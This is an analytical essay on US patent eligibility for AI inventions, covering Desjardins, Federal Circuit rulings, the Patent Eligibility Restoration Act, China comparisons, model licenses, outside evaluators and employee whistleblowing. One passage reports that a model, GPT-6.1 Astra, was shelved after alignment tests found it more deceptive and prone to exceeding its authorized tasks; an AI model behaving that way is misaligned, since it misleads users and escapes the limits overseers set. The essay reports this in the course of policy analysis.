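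Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chair. In its *Final Report* (2021), the commission warned that China was using intellectual property policy as part of its technology strategy, while American court decisions had left inventors unsure what they could patent in AI and biotechnology. It urged the president to make intellectual property a national priority and to consider reforms, including changes to patent eligibility.

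The commission's members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies could gain from more public spending on AI, but it is less clear that they wanted wider patent eligibility, because large software companies had faced fewer patent suits since *Alice*.

### The Patent Office and the courts

The Patent Office has already become friendlier to AI inventions. The turning point was *Ex parte Desjardins*, a September 2025 decision on a Google application. Google claimed a way to address "catastrophic forgetting," in which a model that learns a new task loses its ability to do an old one. The method adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, to improve performance on the new task while protecting performance on the old one.

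The Patent Office's appeals board had rejected the claims as an abstract idea, but a review panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, overruled it. The panel agreed that the claims involved a mathematical concept but found them eligible because, taken as a whole, they improved how the model itself worked. As Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* points out, the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, which Google still had to overcome to get a patent.

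According to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025), the panel called the board's rejection "troubling" because of AI's importance to American interests. Burger had declined in 1980 to weigh the hazards of genetic engineering, and the panel also weighed no hazards, but it did consider AI's national benefits. Those benefits probably did not decide the case, because the panel could reach the same result from existing precedents on software that improves a computer.

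In November, the office made the decision binding on its examiners and appeals board (USPTO, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). On December 5, deputy commissioner Kim added it to the examiners' manual in a memorandum, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025), and told examiners not to dismiss parts of a claim as generic computer components without considering whether they improve the technology. Kim wrote that this was not a new practice, but in effect it was a change of emphasis. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reported that the office was treating AI inventions more favorably than it had in years.

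Two other memoranda from that December encouraged applicants to file a sworn statement with evidence that their invention is eligible. According to the USPTO, examiners must consider the statement and decide whether the evidence makes eligibility more likely than not. The office updated its advice to applicants in April 2026 without changing the eligibility test (Rogitz, 2026, *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance*).

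None of this binds the courts. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit ruled in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent. It reasoned similarly in July 2026 about a deep-learning system that analyzes images of teeth. The Supreme Court refused to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025, and in May 2026 it turned down a petition from the insurer USAA (Fed Circuit Blog, *United Services Automobile Association v. PNC Bank N.A.*). *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that the Court refused two more petitions over computer-related inventions on November 16. These refusals leave the Federal Circuit's law in place, though they do not mean that the justices agree with it.

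An AI company can therefore obtain a patent that a court later invalidates. Coke Morgan Stewart, the patent office's acting director in 2025, warned that a future director could also reverse the office's policies (Stewart (2026), in *IP at a Crossroads*). She was speaking mainly about challenges to existing patents, but the warning applies equally to eligibility guidance.

### What the Restoration Act would change

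Supporters of wider eligibility want Congress to pass the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, the current version of which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons introduced in May 2025. A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) explains that the bill would replace the exceptions judges have created with a written list. The list would exclude mathematical formulas on their own, processes that are substantially economic, social or artistic, processes that happen only in the mind or in nature, and unmodified human genes and natural materials. An invention would still have to be new, nonobvious and adequately described.

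Witnesses at a July 2026 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing disagreed about how much this would change. Andrei Iancu, a former director of the Patent Office, supports the bill. John Lee represents the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Debra Leonard is a pathologist and past president of the association that brought the *Myriad* case. The table combines the hearing testimony with written answers from Iancu (2026), *Questions for the Record*, and Lee (2026), *Responses to Questions for the Record from Chairman Grassley*.

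| Decision | Iancu's view of the bill | Opponents' view |
|---|---|---|
| *Bilski* (2010), hedging price risk | The method stays ineligible as a financial process | Lee: the bill overturns the decision |
| *Mayo* (2012), adjusting a drug's dose | The method becomes eligible, but could still fail as old or obvious | Lee: the bill overturns the decision |
| *Myriad* (2013), isolated human DNA | Merely isolated genes stay ineligible | Leonard: every test purifies DNA, which would count as modifying the gene and make it eligible |
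| *Alice* (2014), settling trades by computer | The method stays ineligible, but the Court's two-step test goes | Lee: claims could qualify by naming an ordinary computer |

Lee argues, for example, that a computer chip programmed to calculate energy from mass with Einstein's equation could be eligible for a patent under the bill, because the equation would then be part of a machine. Iancu relies on a provision under which adding a computer does not make a process eligible if the process doesn't need one. Lee replies that this provision is in a part of the bill that would not enter the patent code, so courts might give it little weight. His objection seems reasonable, and the sponsors could address it by moving the provision into the code.

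The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, said at the hearing that the committee was still trying to understand it. *PERA* (Crane, 2026) still described it as a proposal on November 19. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Tillis is leaving the Senate.

### Whether wider eligibility would help against China

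Tillis warned in 2025 that without reform, the United States "cedes its title as a global leader in intellectual property rights," according to Barnes & Thornburg's *One Step Closer to the Future*. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which Iancu co-chairs, linked the bill to competitiveness and national security in its *Letter RE Hearing on Patent Eligibility* (2026). The Innovation Alliance wrote in the headline of its *Statement on Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) that the bill would "Ensure U.S. Can Compete With China."

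In *Testimony of Andrei Iancu*, Iancu (2026) told senators that China now leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies. He took the figure from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which ranks countries by their share of the most-cited research papers. The figure is good evidence that Chinese science has improved, but it provides little evidence about patent eligibility, because researchers can publish a result whether or not anyone can patent it.

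Lee answered with his own figures. The Patent Office granted nearly 50,000 AI patents in 2023, and AI patenting has grown faster since *Alice* than before. In 2025 American companies received 75% of the world's venture capital for AI, about 15 times as much as Chinese companies. These figures show that narrow eligibility has not prevented an AI boom, but not that it helped, since investors would probably have funded AI after 2022 under either rule.

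Lee also argued that stronger American patents would not particularly favor Americans. Most new US patents go to foreign owners. The Chinese company Huawei received nearly 3,500 in 2025, the fourth most of any company, although US sanctions effectively ban it from the American market. A US patent covers only activity in the United States, so its owner cannot sue a factory in Shenzhen unless the factory's products enter the country. This is a strong objection to widening eligibility as a way to compete with China. Patents could still help an American start-up raise money, which is a better argument for the bill.

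Iancu says small companies need patents because they lack the scale and legal budgets of large ones. But EFF's *Strong Opposition to the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA)* (2026), a letter from groups representing start-ups and independent software developers, opposes the bill. Lee adds that an AI system has so many components that its developer might have to license a great many patents. By one estimate, suits by companies that own patents mainly to demand payment cost American businesses nearly $30 billion a year before *Alice*.

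Iancu and Lee also disagree about whether the current law is predictable. Iancu pointed out that by 2021 all twelve judges then on the Federal Circuit had publicly criticized it. Lee cited a study finding that from 2012 to 2023 the court upheld 85.3% of district court eligibility rulings and 95.5% of the Patent Office's. Both can be right, because judges can consistently apply a rule they dislike.

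### Whether patents would bring AI into the open

Iancu's other main argument is closer to safety. He wrote that if patents are unreliable, companies will keep training methods, model designs and data secret, and their AI research will "go dark." He added that large companies are better at keeping secrets than small ones.

The study by Acikalin and colleagues, which Iancu cites for its finding on nondisclosure agreements, provides some evidence for this. He does not mention that an earlier version found that smaller companies' research spending rose.

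A patent would disclose little of what an outsider needs to judge whether an AI model is safe. The law does not normally require the applicant to publish the model's parameters, source code, training data or safety test results. A company could patent the method in *Desjardins*, keep the model trained with it secret, and never report how the model behaves. Wider eligibility might therefore make companies more open about techniques without strengthening the norm that outsiders should be able to check a product's safety.

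### Chinese and European rules

Iancu told the Senate that China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea all take a more permissive approach to eligibility. For software, this is broadly true of the eligibility test itself. The European Patent Office treats almost any claim that includes a computer as eligible, but it ignores the nontechnical parts when deciding whether the invention is obvious, so many claims fail at that stage. The comparison is weaker for diagnostics. European law excludes diagnostic methods practiced on the human body, though not laboratory tests on samples, and Chinese law excludes methods of diagnosing disease.

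Unlike American law, both systems also let examiners consider public harm. The European Patent Convention bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend public order or morality. In the Harvard mouse case, the European office's appeals board told examiners to weigh the animals' suffering and possible environmental risks against the benefit to people. China bars patents on inventions that harm the public interest. Its patent office added AI examples to its examination guidelines, effective January 2026, including an emergency decision system for driverless cars that takes account of pedestrians' sex and age.

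These provisions bring into patent law the weighing of hazards that Burger thought should be left to politicians. But they probably do little to prevent harm, because refusing a patent does not forbid anyone to use the invention and may even make it free for others to use.

China and the EU also regulate AI itself. Since August 2023, companies in China that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. These rules mostly concern political content, so they are not a model for preventing accidents, but they do delay products. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, partly to help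 European companies compete.

In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment found that Japan, the rival Americans feared most, had stricter recombinant DNA rules than the United States. The comparison with China on AI is less clear because the two countries regulate different things, but American companies' Chinese rivals also face rules.

### What AI developers rely on

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a good example of how little patents have mattered to the leading developers. Google applied for a patent on it in May 2017 and published the design the next month in *Attention Is All You Need*. By the time the Patent Office granted the patent in 2019, OpenAI was already building its GPT models on the published design. Google has not used the patent to stop OpenAI or anyone else.

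Secrecy increased later, for other reasons. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, training data or methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. Filing a patent requires a much shorter delay.

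OpenAI holds some patents but has pledged to use them only defensively, which would make little sense if its business depended on using patents to exclude rivals. Companies also protect what they know through employment contracts and trade secret suits. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away employees to obtain secrets.

Computing power is a further barrier, because few can afford to train a leading model even though anyone can read the transformer paper. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the hardware and energy used to train GPT-4 cost about $40 million, and that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A company with enough chips and a lead of several months has less need for a patent, which usually takes years to obtain and may cover a method that is out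 of date by then.

The 50,000 AI patents of 2023 are consistent with this, because many companies that use AI are not trying to build the best general-purpose model, and patents matter a great deal to some of them. The recent court cases involved companies that schedule events, straighten teeth and collect data from farm equipment. The Restoration Act would help such companies most. It would probably do little to change how openly or carefully the leading developers work, because they would still have the same reasons for secrecy.

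### Speed, and competition as an argument against rules

Competition has put pressure on safety testing at AI companies, as it did on precautions in the insulin race. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

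There is also evidence of restraint. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It had reportedly been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

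OpenAI gave up a launch during fierce competition, though no patent or license required it to. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that racing companies always release what they have. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, just as Genentech's safer route to insulin was also its faster one. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

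The campaign against state AI laws closely resembles earlier lobbying over biotechnology regulation. In 1977 Harvard wanted a federal law to override local rules on recombinant DNA. In 2025 opponents of state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would help China, and Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Patents do not explain this campaign, since companies that expect to profit from a technology have a reason to resist regulation whether or not patents protect those profits.

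The argument against a patchwork of local rules has some merit, but the biotechnology companies in Cambridge accepted strict local rules in return for certainty. Their experience is better evidence for clear rules than for having none.

### Safety conditions in model licenses

Some AI developers let anyone download a model's parameters and run it. Meta has released its Llama models under licenses that forbid uses such as developing weapons, much as Stanford's gene-splicing licenses asked companies to follow safety guidelines. These conditions rest on contract and copyright, but copyright may not cover a model's parameters, since a computer calculates them.

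Enforcement of these license conditions is as weak as it was at Stanford. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it could not take the model back. Days later Meta began to allow American defense agencies to use Llama, so the restriction also depended on what Meta wanted at the time. Users who dislike such conditions can choose another model, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025 under a license with almost no restrictions. The Broad Institute's limits on gene editing had more force because seed companies could not easily avoid its patents.

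Developers have much more control if they keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it. They can watch for dangerous requests and close a customer's account, which neither Stanford nor the Broad Institute could do. But customers have to trust the developer, and outside researchers can study the model only on the developer's terms.

### Outside evaluators

AI companies' terms of use are the counterpart of the seed companies' research agreements. AI companies control access to their models through contracts and by keeping the parameters on their own computers, so they don't need patents to restrict testing. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these terms discouraged independent safety research, because researchers who tested for dangerous behavior risked losing their accounts or being sued. They asked companies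 to promise not to punish good-faith research.

Two companies went further in 2026 with a few chosen evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

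METR's terms at Anthropic are better than those the corn scientists had, since Syngenta could end a comparison by withdrawing permission. An outside reviewer working inside the company can also see problems that testing the finished product would miss. Some redaction is reasonable, because a report might explain how to misuse a model or reveal a trade secret.

The agreements still have two weaknesses that the seed and gene-therapy cases exposed. Companies choose their evaluators and could decline to renew an agreement if they disliked the findings. Redactions are also hard for outsiders to judge. NIH eventually barred gene therapy researchers from marking their safety reports confidential. No agency sets a similar limit for AI evaluators, so Anthropic and METR decide between themselves what counts as "narrow". Data on how often companies request redactions and delays, and why, would be useful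 evidence of whether the arrangement works.

### Employees' shares

Many employees of AI companies, who may be the first to notice a hazard, own shares or similar stakes in their employers, as James Wilson did in Genovo. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to give up a stake worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

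This threat was more direct than anything in the record on Wilson, whose shares gave him a reason to keep quiet but did not depend on his silence. It did not silence Kokotajlo, which shows that a financial stake doesn't determine what people do. In June 2024 he and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. A 2025 California law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state.

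Boyer's and Wilson's shares were valuable partly because Genentech and Genovo could expect patents. But investors value leading AI companies mainly for their models, customers and computing power, so changing patent eligibility would hardly affect how much their employees stand to lose.

### Patents on AI precautions

Wider eligibility could do more harm if companies patented safety methods. Kim notes that the examiners' manual already lists a virus-scanning method and a way of detecting suspicious network activity among inventions that courts have found eligible. By the same reasoning, a company could patent a way of monitoring an AI model or of training it to refuse dangerous requests.

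Engineers might avoid a patented safety method even if licenses were cheap, as they did with the encryption mode OCB. There is no well-documented case of a patent keeping an AI developer from taking a precaution. Such a case would probably affect free models and small companies first, since the largest companies can trade licenses or afford to go to court. The largest companies could remove the danger at little expense by promising not to enforce patents on safety methods. OpenAI's pledge partly does this, but it still allows the company to use its patents defensively.

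### Where the comparison fails

NIH could set rules for recombinant DNA research because it paid for much of it. No federal agency has similar influence over the developers of leading AI models, because private investors and large technology companies pay for that work. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. The government could also attach conditions to the AI services it buys, but these would bind only companies that want its business. The Bayh-Dole Act barely applies to leading AI developers because federal grants did not pay for most of their inventions.

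Stanford licensed gene splicing to hundreds of companies, while perhaps a dozen in the world can train the most powerful AI models. A regulator could more easily watch a dozen companies, and a dozen could more easily agree on common precautions. But each has more influence over lawmakers than a typical biotechnology company had in 1980, and if one turns away an outsider, the outsider has few others to study.

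Scientists also became less worried about recombinant DNA for reasons that may not apply to AI. Their reassuring conclusions about the standard laboratory bacterium stayed true as research continued. AI companies release a stronger model every few months, so a reassuring test of one model is weak evidence about its successors. Regulators who copied NIH's timetable and relaxed their rules after a few years without incident would be assuming that the hazard stays the same.

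### Asilomar and AI

AI researchers have deliberately drawn on the history of recombinant DNA. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 recombinant DNA meeting. One of the resulting principles called for AI developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and no leading developer announced a pause. The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA experiments held, and the scientists who had asked for it included people doing those experiments.

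Historians disagree about whether Asilomar is a good model for any technology. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that people remember it as proof that scientists can govern themselves, and that self-governance won scientists autonomy in the short run but eventually produced distrust. Stanford's patent application, which few participants knew about, supports Hurlbut's argument. When AI companies propose rules for themselves, the public has similar grounds to ask what the companies stand to gain.

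Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, organized a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025. In the university's article *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he instead connects present debates about AI with a 1976 hearing in Cambridge, where residents demanded a say over recombinant DNA. According to the article, the resulting rules helped make Cambridge a capital of biotechnology. This probably overstates the rules' effect, since companies came mainly for the universities.

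Cambridge is the more useful precedent of the two, because its board included people with no stake in the research and its rules bound companies as well as universities. It is harder to copy for AI. The city could inspect all of its laboratories, and most of the risk from a leak fell on its residents. An AI model that a company runs in one state can affect people anywhere, most of whom cannot vote where the company is based. California comes closest to the power Cambridge had, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.
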